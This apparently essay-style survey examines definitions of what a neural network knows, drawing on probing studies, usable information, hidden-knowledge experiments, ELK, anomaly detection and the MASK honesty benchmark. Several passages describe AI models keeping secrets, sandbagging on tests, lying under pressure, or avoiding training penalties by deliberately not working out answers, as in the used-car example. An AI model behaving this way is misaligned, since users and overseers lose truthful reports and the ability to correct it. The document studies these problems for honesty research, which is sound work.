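1. BERT calculates its activity from the sentence alone. Processing data cannot add information about anything else, so the activity has at most as much information about *T* as the sentence does.
2. Assume that different sentences always produce different activity. This is a mild assumption, because two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly.
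3. The activity then determines the sentence, so the sentence also has at most as much information about *T* as the activity does. The two amounts are equal.

So we can know before any experiment that BERT's activity contains all the grammatical information in the sentence. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as the network produces different activity for different sentences.

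This is very close to the definition of *K*. Let the network's activity be its local state, and let the points be the sentences it might receive. If the sentence determines whether a word is a noun, the activity does too, and the network implicitly knows the answer. Likewise, a network that has just read a 617-digit product of two primes implicitly knows the primes. The main difference is that mutual information counts partial reductions in uncertainty, while *K* requires the fact to hold at every point with the same local state.

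Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT, in eleven languages, with fastText, a simpler method that gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. BERT's activity determines which word it represents, so in theory it can't contain less information than fastText's numbers. Yet their estimate of the information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by about 4% of the total uncertainty. With limited training data, the probes had failed to extract information that was there. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

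It helps to separate three claims about a network and a fact:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The fact is present | The network's activity determines it |
| The fact is readable | An outsider with limited resources can work it out from the activity |
| The fact is used | The network's behaviour depends on the activity that carries it |

Presence corresponds to *K*, and readability to what an extractor shows. Use is the closest of the three to explicit knowledge.

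### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a definition of information that depends on the observer's abilities. The researcher chooses a set *V* of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. A predictor *f* looks at *x* and assigns a probability to each possible value of *Y*. If it gave probability *p* to the value that turns out to be correct, its penalty is −log₂ *p*, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 0 for certainty. The definitions are:

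*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average penalty that any predictor in *V* achieves when it sees *X*

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) = the lowest average penalty that any predictor in *V* achieves without seeing *X*

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

The last quantity is the usable information that *X* gives about *Y*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, it equals ordinary mutual information.

Encrypting a single bit shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a network stores both the random key and the encrypted bit from the earlier example of a one-bit message, in which a key of 1 flips the message. All four cases are equally likely:

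| Key | Encrypted bit | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two stored bits determine the message, so they carry 1 bit of ordinary information about it. Let *V* be the set of logistic probes, which multiply each stored bit by a weight, add the results and a constant, and turn the total into a probability that the message is 1. The best-fitting probe is the one whose average prediction matches the actual frequency of 1s in the message overall, among cases where the key is 1, and among cases where the encrypted bit is 1. That frequency is 50% in all three groups, so the best probe always predicts 50%. Its penalty is 1 bit whether or not it sees the stored bits, so the usable information is 0.

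If a later layer decrypts the message and stores the result, a logistic probe on that layer can read it, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Unlike mutual information, usable information can therefore increase through computation.

Xu and colleagues make the same point about RSA, where the encrypted text gives almost no usable information to a program that can only process ordinary language. Usable information also depends on direction. Two large primes give full usable information about their product because multiplication is fast, but as far as anyone has publicly shown, the product gives efficient programs very little usable information about the primes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks, noting that a layer can have high mutual information with a property but low usable information about it if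 the layer encodes the property in a complicated way.

The amount of usable information depends on the choice of *V*, just as algorithmic knowledge depends on the choice of algorithm. Both also have the same loophole, a program with a built-in table of answers. If the numbers to be factored come from a fixed list and *V* contains every fast program, one of those programs has the factors stored in it, so all the information about the factors counts as usable, even if nobody could find that program.

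### What epiplexity adds

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that Xu and colleagues limit the time it takes to use a predictor but not the time it takes to find one. They also want to separate the patterns that an observer can learn from data from the part that stays unpredictable. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, they choose the program *P* that minimises

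length of *P* + average penalty of *P* on the data.

The length of the best program, in bits, is the data's epiplexity, and the program's average penalty is the time-bounded entropy. When length counts toward the score, storing a table of secret factors gives no advantage, because the table adds at least as many bits to the program as it removes from the penalties.

The two quantities differ for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues proved that for observers limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of such output is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to a constant, which means the output is almost pure noise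 to them, with nothing to learn.

They also trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell repeatedly changes according to a simple rule based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, which has little of either quantity. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results look random to them. They kept improving on rule 54 with more training, because its results mix unpredictable detail with learnable patterns.

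Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited compute can take from data, regardless of what the structure is about. It is useful for choosing training data, but it can't show whether a particular network has learned a particular fact.

### Has the probe learned the answer itself?

A probe's success may come more from its own training than from what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. Their main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, so "dog" might be labelled a verb wherever it occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on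 the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model:

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

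The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

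Pimentel and colleagues disagreed with this method. If the aim is to measure information, they argued, a probe learning the task is no different from the network's activity encoding the answer, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They added that selectivity penalises memorisation, although memorising words is part of learning a language. They are right about total information, but their own theorem already establishes how much there is. Control tasks instead measure how much the probe itself contributes to the result. Low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. It doesn't show that the network lacks the property.

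A probe may also rely on a clue that happens to accompany the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that mainly recognises particular words. Researchers can design controls for specific clues. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a piece of a model's activity would succeed. Transplants from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among pieces from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

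### Facts that models hold but do not state

Language models also store facts about the world in their weights, and several studies test whether they store more facts than they express. Measuring mutual information can't settle this. Whether "Volvo Buses" correctly answers a particular question never changes, so the text of the question and answer determines whether the answer is right. Any network that represents different texts differently, even an untrained one, therefore contains the information about which answers are right.

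Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared two ways of ranking answers. They gave about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and used another language model to judge which were correct. A model's score on a question is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer ranks higher.

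Three external rankings used only the model's output probabilities. The first used the probability of generating the answer, the second adjusted this for the answer's length, and the third used the probability of the model outputting "True" when asked if the answer was correct. The internal ranking came from a linear probe that Gekhman and colleagues had trained on other questions.

One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma generated one correct answer, "Volvo", and four incorrect ones, such as "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The researchers added a second correct answer, "Volvo Buses", which Gemma had never generated. This made eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer had the higher probability of being generated in three pairs, the higher probability of "True" in five, and the higher probe score in all eight.

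On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best external ranking, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared and that the answer's probability was below 1%.

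The experiment shows that a probe can read these facts from the model's activity, but not that the model uses what the probe reads. The size of the gap also depends on which external rankings are compared with the internal one. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden only if the internal ranking beats every possible ranking based on output probabilities, but they tested only three.

### When the answer is already in the output scores

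In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3 models 1,200 logic problems, each with a set of premises and a possible conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid, and the others contained a single change that made them invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" every time.

The table reports each ranking's AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

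| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the model's output scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of a linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the output scores with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Before it answers, a model scores each possible next word. The smallest model always scored "YES" higher than "NO", but the difference was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold for this difference on some argument structures and tested it on others, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the model's internal activity. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. Another problem was that 113 of the largest model's 1,200 written answers contained neither "YES"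 nor "NO".

In the smallest model, probes had an AUC of at most 0.60 up to layer 4 but about 0.95 by layer 16. The premises and the conclusion determine whether the conclusion is valid, so this information was present from the start. The network's computation made it readable, as decryption did in the example of the encrypted bit.

Villuri and colleagues also checked whether the probe was only judging how plausible the conclusions sounded. Without the premises, its AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so plausibility explains much of the signal but not all of it. When the invalid conclusions used the same words in swapped roles, the AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.592. In a separate task, the model had to judge whether an ant would end up at a stated position after a series of moves. On long paths that the model couldn't follow, the probe found almost nothing, which suggests that the method doesn't add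 knowledge the model lacks.

They conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This is convincing for their logic problems, but a badly placed threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because that study compared rankings, and moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. The two studies also tested different abilities, judging an argument and recalling a fact.

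The smallest model contained information that it didn't use. Whether the conclusion was valid affected the scores in the last step of the computation but didn't change any of the 1,200 answers.

### Facts that depend on the question

A purely behavioural test can be used on models whose internal activity is not public. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model usually answers each of four questions correctly. The questions ask about the fact in both directions, with two wordings for each. A model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

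GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without writing out intermediate reasoning. In models built for such reasoning, writing it out recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but at most 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may be enough to elicit some knowledge that appears hidden.

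These results show that the models can use stored information, not just that an outsider can read it, because the models themselves produced the answers. Since the passages don't contain the answers and the researchers chose facts that are hard to guess, a correct completion is good evidence that the model used something it had stored. But whether a model can use what it has stored depends on the question and on how much computation it is allowed before answering, as in definitions of resource-bounded knowledge.

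### Models trained to keep a secret

It is hard to be sure which facts a model has learned from ordinary training data. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) therefore trained models to hold known secrets and tested ways to extract them, using prompts and the models' internal activity. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a version of this experiment with 20 copies of a model, each of which hints at one secret word but never names it.

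*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model, called an oracle, to answer questions about another model's activity. The researchers recorded the activity of secret-keeping models on prompts that didn't mention the secret, and asked the oracle what the secret was. For every type of secret, the oracle did better than all the earlier methods of reading internal activity that they compared it with.

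An oracle may also guess the secret word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore includes prompts on unrelated subjects, such as simple arithmetic, which serve the same purpose as control tasks for probes. The secret word should play no part in the model's activity on these prompts, so an oracle that still names it often is probably not reading it from the activity.

An oracle that passes this test shows that an outsider can read the secret. There is separate evidence that these models use the secret, because a model can't give hints about a word unless the word affects its output. But neither result shows that the activity the oracle reads produces the hints.

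*Seamless Deception* (2026) trains a classifier to identify models that are concealing knowledge, using short stories the models write on unrelated subjects. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a model is concealing something, not what it is concealing. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese models, which are a more realistic test because nobody built their concealment for an experiment.

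### Why use requires an intervention

Suppose two units in a network, A and B, always hold the same bit, and the next layer computes the network's answer from A alone. A probe can read the bit perfectly from either unit. The recorded activity and answers would be the same on every input if the network used B instead. In a tiny network, a researcher could tell which unit is used by inspecting the connections, but a large network has far too many paths to follow.

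An experiment called a causal intervention can tell the two possibilities apart by giving A and B different values, which never happens when the network runs normally. If changing A changes the answer and changing B does not, the network uses A.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied this idea to probes in 2021. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how they used a linear probe to find the direction in a model's activity that encodes a property. This direction is the weighted combination of units that the probe reads. They then removed it and measured how much the model's performance changed. A probe can be accurate even when removing the direction doesn't change performance. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that internal representations become readable before they have causal effects.

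Interventions can also show that a model has an ability it is not displaying. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) changed an internal signal in models trained to do badly on tests, which restored their performance without changing the weights.

Gekhman and colleagues' experiment would need a similar step to show that the model uses the signal the probe reads. A researcher could strengthen that signal for "Volvo Buses" and check whether the model becomes more likely to accept that answer. Villuri and colleagues describe their own probe results as correlational because they did not change the model's activity to move its threshold.

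Interventions can also mislead. If removing a signal has no effect, the network may have switched to a second copy that the next layer can also read. If removing it makes performance much worse, the removal may have damaged something else that shares the same units. Removing a random direction of the same size for comparison shows how much harm any such change would do. The result also applies only to the behaviour that the researcher measured. A network may use a signal about whether a statement is true when it answers yes-or-no questions, but not when it writes a story.

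## Which notion of knowledge should an honesty specification for a neural network use?

An honesty specification relates what a network says to what it knows, so it needs a definition of "knows". Halpern and colleagues give a rule that can serve as a starting point. If someone asks the agent "does *φ* hold?" and *Kφ* is true, the agent says "Yes".

Their rule is the kind of instruction found in a knowledge-based program. Such a program specifies what an agent should do in each state of knowledge, but not how the agent can find out what it knows. A computer can't run the program until a programmer replaces each test of *K* with a procedure. Halpern and colleagues call the result an algorithmic program because it tests for algorithmic knowledge, *X*, instead.

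The two kinds of program can behave differently even in ordinary software. Suppose computer A keeps sending a message to computer B until it knows that B has received it. A then hears from computer C, which could not have sent its message unless B had already received A's. A now implicitly knows that B has the message, but a typical program keeps sending until B's acknowledgement arrives. Halpern and colleagues conclude that designers who say "once A knows" often mean a particular test rather than *K*. If A then told a user it didn't know whether B had the message, it would break the rule with *K*, although its program simply doesn't make the inference.

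A program like this contains only a few knowledge tests, so its designer can write a suitable algorithm for each one. But a rule for answering questions contains a test for every sentence a user might ask about. No practical algorithm can settle all of them, so the rule has to specify what a network should do about facts it can't work out.

### False statements, silence and "I don't know"

The rule also demands more than honesty, because it forbids silence. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues separate three properties of an AI system:

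- It is truthful if everything it asserts is true.
- It is honest if it believes everything it asserts.
- It is undeluded if everything it believes is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A system that never asserts anything is trivially truthful and honest, and one without beliefs is trivially undeluded. Evans points out that a truthful system may give vague answers, refuse to answer or withhold information.

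Let *N* stand for whichever notion of knowledge the specification uses. We can then separate three rules:

- No lying: never assert *φ* when *N*(not *φ*) is true.
- No false ignorance: never say "I don't know whether *φ*" when *Nφ* or *N*(not *φ*) is true.
- Duty to answer: when someone asks whether *φ* holds and *Nφ* is true, say "Yes".

Suppose a bank's chatbot knows that a customer is overdrawn, and a stranger asks whether they are. If the chatbot says "No, the account is in credit", it lies. If it says "I don't know", it falsely claims ignorance. If it says "I can't discuss other people's accounts", it breaks only the duty to answer, and most people would want it to refuse. An honesty specification needs rules against lying and falsely claiming ignorance. The duty to answer belongs in a separate rule about when a system should be forthcoming.

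The ban on lying is weaker than the definition of honesty in *Truthful AI*, which requires the system to believe what it asserts. A network that states a guess as a fact has no belief either way, so it isn't lying, but it isn't honest by that definition.

The reply "I don't know" is harder to judge because it can express either a lack of information or a failure to compute, which is the difference between a knowledge algorithm's "No" and its "?". To answer a question about *φ*, a network could run such an algorithm on both *φ* and "not *φ*":

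| Result of the algorithm | Accurate reply to "Is *φ* true?" |
|---|---|
| "Yes" for *φ* | "Yes" |
| "Yes" for "not *φ*" | "No" |
| "No" for both | "My information doesn't settle it" |
| Anything else | "I haven't been able to work it out" |

The difference matters because a user who is told "my information doesn't settle it" should look for more evidence, while more computing time might be enough for one who is told "I haven't been able to work it out".

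*X* is false whether the algorithm answers "No" or "?", so a specification has to mention the answers and define them. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella informally describe "No" as meaning that the agent can compute that *φ* is false. On that reading, the algorithm would have to answer "?" both when it lacks information and when it cannot compute the answer, so its output would not distinguish the two kinds of ignorance.

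### Four cases

Consider four situations in which a network replies "I don't know":

1. **The number.** The prompt contains a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A user asks whether the smaller prime's hundredth binary digit is 1.
2. **The unopened message.** The network schedules deliveries. It holds an encrypted message and the key, but it has not decrypted the message. A user asks whether the message says that the warehouse will close.
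3. **The opened message.** The network has decrypted the message, found that the warehouse closes tomorrow, and moved tomorrow's deliveries to another day. The user asks the same question.
4. **The puzzle.** The prompt contains a logic puzzle that the network can solve only by writing several pages of reasoning. The user asks for the solution, and the network replies at once.

Only the reply about the opened message is clearly dishonest in the everyday sense. The table shows which replies break the rule against false ignorance under different definitions of knowledge.

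| The network knows the answer if ... | Number | Unopened message | Opened message | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its state determines the answer (*K*) | breach | breach | breach | breach |
| its state determines the answer and it has the vocabulary (awareness) | breach | breach | breach | breach |
| it gives the answer when asked (*X*, from its own replies) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
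| an outside probe can read the answer (*X*, from a probe) | allowed | depends on the probe | depends on the probe | depends on the probe |
| it can compute the answer within a set limit (bounded knowledge) | allowed | breach | breach | depends on the limit |
| it has already computed the answer | allowed | allowed | breach | allowed |
| its actions depend on the answer | allowed | allowed | breach | allowed |

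### Why *K* turns mistakes into lies

If the specification used *K*, a network could comply in the number example only by breaking RSA or refusing to reply. A specification that no practical system can meet is a poor guide for engineers, and every network that sees a large number would count as dishonest under it.

*K* causes a similar problem for the ban on lying, because a definition of lying based on *K* can't distinguish dishonesty from error on any question that the network's state settles. Suppose a network multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8,041 instead of 8,051. The correct product is the same at every point of the system, so the network implicitly knows that 8,041 is wrong, and stating it counts as a lie. By the same definition, every student who gave the wrong price for the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle lied.

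Awareness doesn't help define what the network knows. If being aware of a sentence means having the vocabulary for it, the network already has all the words it needs. If a modeller instead picks by hand which sentences the network is aware of, the specification assumes what it was supposed to determine.

*K* is still the right notion for statements about what the network's information settles. "My information doesn't settle it" is true exactly when neither *Kφ* nor *K*(not *φ*) is true. If a network gave this reply about the hundredth digit, the reply would be false, however hard factoring is.

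### Whose algorithm?

*X* allows for limits on computation, but someone has to specify which algorithm counts as the network's knowledge algorithm. A security analyst can write one for an attacker, but no part of a neural network is labelled as its knowledge algorithm.

The specification becomes trivial if it defines knowledge by the network's own way of answering questions, which is the obvious choice. If the algorithm's output is whatever the network replies to a question, then *Xφ* means "the network says 'Yes' to *φ*". The duty to answer becomes "if the network says 'Yes', it says 'Yes'". A network that replies "I don't know" never breaks the rule against falsely claiming ignorance, because its reply makes *Xφ* false. The ban on lying only forbids the network to assert both a sentence and its negation, so a network can lie and still comply if it doesn't contradict itself.

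Requiring the algorithm to be sound doesn't solve this, because soundness rules out honest mistakes as well as lies. The resulting specification would require truthfulness rather than honesty.

An engineer could instead use an outside probe as the algorithm. The verdict then depends on the probe's strength. In the earlier example of a one-bit message, a logistic probe could learn nothing from the key and the encrypted bit, while a slightly more powerful probe could combine them. Switching to the second probe would change the verdict on a network that had not decrypted its message from honest to dishonest, even though the network itself had not changed. A weak probe can also miss real dishonesty. If the scheduling network stores "the warehouse closes tomorrow" in a code too complicated for the probe to read, the network could deny this information just after acting on it and still be judged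 honest.

It is better to treat a probe as evidence about what a network knows than as the definition of what it knows. Treating it as evidence lets an engineer measure and correct its errors, which would be impossible if the probe were right by definition.

### Limits on effort, and the reward for not finding out

Bounded knowledge handles the number correctly if the specification fixes a program and a limit. As before, requiring only that some fast program exists would return us to *K*. For a language model, a natural choice of program is the model itself, answering a neutral version of the question with a fixed limit on written reasoning.

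Whether the model knows the solution to the puzzle then depends on its allowance. It doesn't know the solution with ten words and may know it with ten thousand. This isn't a defect if the specification states the allowance. But under this rule a network must compute up to its allowance before it can safely say "I don't know", so every hard question takes a lot of computation. The rule also treats the unopened message as known, although a mail server that holds a million encrypted messages and their keys is hardly dishonest if it hasn't read them.

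A narrower rule would cover only answers that the network has already computed. Its results are sensible in all four cases, but it rewards a network for not working out answers. If engineers penalise a network in training whenever it claims ignorance of something it has computed, the network can avoid the penalty by giving the answer or by no longer computing the answer. A model that sells used cars might have each car's service history and a list of recalled parts. If it never compares the two, it can tell every buyer that it doesn't know of any recalled parts in the car without breaking the rule.

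*Truthful AI* describes a related problem, which it calls strategic delusion. If regulators enforce only honesty, a system that benefits from a falsehood can comply by coming to believe it. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard resembles bounded knowledge because it depends on what a system could have worked out, not on what this one did. It would apply to a sales model that said "this car has no recalled parts" without checking, but not to one that said "I don't know", since that asserts nothing about the car.

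More specific replies remove part of the difficulty. Suppose "I can't work it out" means that the network couldn't do so even with the time and tools it normally has. The table shows which replies would be true:

| Case | "My information doesn't settle it" | "I can't work it out" | "I haven't worked it out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | false | true | true |
| Unopened message | false | false | true |
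| Opened message | false | false | false |
| Puzzle | false | false | true |

Each reply is about a different kind of knowledge: implicit knowledge, bounded knowledge and completed computation. A specification can therefore require the network to give the reply that fits, rather than choose one notion for every sentence, so that a user who is told "I haven't decrypted it" can ask the network to decrypt it.

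Specific replies don't remove the reward for not investigating, since the sales model could truthfully say "I haven't checked" to every buyer. To remove it, engineers need to add a separate duty to investigate, such as a rule that the model must compare the service history with the recall list before it discusses a car. How much effort this duty requires should depend on what is at stake.

### Information that guides action

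Another proposal is that a network knows whatever it uses to choose its actions. This matches the everyday judgement about the opened message. The network moved the deliveries because the warehouse was closing, so it can't fairly claim not to know about the closure.

The proposal needs a careful definition of "uses". Suppose a network encrypts messages with the 617-digit product. Its output depends on the stored number, and the number determines the hundredth digit of the smaller prime. If using a fact only meant depending on activity that carries it, the network would be using the digit, and we would be back to *K*. A stricter definition has two conditions:

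- some feature of the network's activity tracks whether *φ* is true;
- changing that feature, and nothing else, would change what the network does.

For the opened message, a researcher could change the internal record from "closes tomorrow" to "stays open" and see whether the network leaves the deliveries where they are. The researcher can't do the same for the digit, because the network has no separate feature for it. The encrypted output depends on the stored number, so it changes even if the researcher swaps in another number whose smaller prime has the same hundredth digit.

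Claiming ignorance is itself an action. If the network says "I don't know" only when a message contains bad news, its reply depends on the content, so the network is using information it claims not to have.

This definition also makes the rule harder to avoid without hurting performance. The scheduling network could avoid it only by ignoring its messages, and it would then schedule deliveries badly. The protection is weaker when information matters to the user but doesn't help the network with its task, as with the sales model, which could ignore recalls and perform just as well.

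One harder problem is information that the network has but hasn't acted on. Suppose the message also mentions the manager's birthday, which makes no difference to deliveries. The network still shouldn't deny having read it. We could count information as known if the network would act on it in other circumstances, for example by telling the manager's assistant. But in some circumstances the network would also decrypt a message it hasn't opened, so this test would count too much as knowledge unless we also require that the relevant feature already exists when the user asks.

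The other problem is that a network may use a feature without being able to put it into words. A spam filter might react to a pattern in message timing that tracks whether the sender is a machine. If the part that writes replies can't access that pattern, "I don't know whether the sender is a machine" is not a lie. It would be a lie only if the network could have used the feature when it replied, and translating a feature into words takes computation. The definition based on use therefore still needs a limit on effort, but only for the translation, not for working out the fact.

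### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about the gap between what a network uses and what it reports. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video may look good because someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so it seems to "know" about it.

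The researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal activity. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's activity that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words.
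- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and says that.

When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator outputs that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator that it is safe.

A successful method must produce a model that never gives an answer that it "unambiguously" knows to be worse than another. The model must also run in about the same time as the original and perform its original task about as well. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge, but they list features that together would strongly suggest that a model knew the better answer. Among them are:

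- The question is clearly about something in the real world with effects that people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the thing in question, and this correlation causes the model to perform better in training.
- The same feature improves the model's output on the particular input at hand.

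This is close to the definition based on use, but it refers to performance in training instead of actions. By these criteria, the scheduling network knows about the closure once it has opened the message. It does not know the digit or the content of the unopened message, because no feature of its computation tracks them. Christiano and colleagues mention encrypted text as something an AI system would find prohibitively hard to decipher. They say that the criteria are not necessary for knowledge, and that people must judge what a model really knew until someone solves the problem.

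The limit on running time matters because translation can take a lot of computation. One of their ideas was to penalise reporters that compute a lot. A direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while a human simulator has to do its own reasoning. But if the predictor uses ten trillion variables, finding the diamond among them might take more computation than simulating a person, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

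The problem, which researchers call ELK, is also broader than honesty. A reporter might fail to mention tampering because it can't read the predictor. It wouldn't be lying, but the owner would still lose the diamond. Christiano and colleagues list defining "honesty" among the problems they are not working on.

### Asking whether the reason is normal

In late 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a method that avoids asking what a model knows. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond actually stayed in the vault, and find an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces a predicted picture of a diamond. For a new plan, they check whether the same explanation still applies. Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because the camera keeps recording light from the same stable object. If a robber swaps it for a perfect copy between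 two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason, so the system raises an alarm.

This method replaces the problem of defining knowledge with the problems of defining an explanation and deciding which differences matter. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, gives the example of a robber who attacks with tiny robots that never appeared in the training cases, and an AI system that honestly defeats them with tiny robots of its own. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the method may raise a false alarm.

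The critique also discusses a simpler version of the task that is relevant to the puzzle case. Suppose a slow, trusted model reaches its answers through long written reasoning, while a faster model gives the same answers immediately. Researchers want to detect when the fast model deliberately gives a different answer, without running the slow one. They could look for parts of the fast model that correspond to steps in the slow model's reasoning. The critique gives reason to doubt that such parts exist in general. A strong chess program often chooses the same move as an exhaustive search of every line of play, but its activity need not contain anything like that search. If this is right, we can't tell what a network has already worked out by looking for the steps a slower reasoner would have written down.

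Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many anomaly detectors on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

In an overview of its work, ARC says it no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. In a later overview, a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" while the group tries to understand why models perform well at all.

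### The MASK benchmark

A behavioural test needs a definition that researchers can apply to thousands of replies. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. The test has about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It compares two kinds of reply:

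1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. Another language model reads the reply and records which answer it commits to, if any. A phrase such as "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same claim three times without pressure. For yes-or-no claims, two indirect questions check whether the model's other answers fit. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has "no belief" about the claim.

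The model lies if, under pressure, it commits to an answer that differs from its belief. Evasive replies and cases with no belief don't count as lies. Accuracy is a separate score that compares the belief with the truth, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but honest. *K* could not distinguish dishonesty from inaccuracy for a question that the model's state settles.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list the share of lies for ten of them, which ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean the two orderings match exactly). But they also tended to lie more, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between computation and honesty.

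The scoring could explain part of this second result, because larger models give consistent answers more often and so more often have a belief to contradict. But in a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the researchers replied that leaving out the examples with no belief gives qualitatively similar results.

Two checks support the labels. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had replied, they also asked it, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases in which it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

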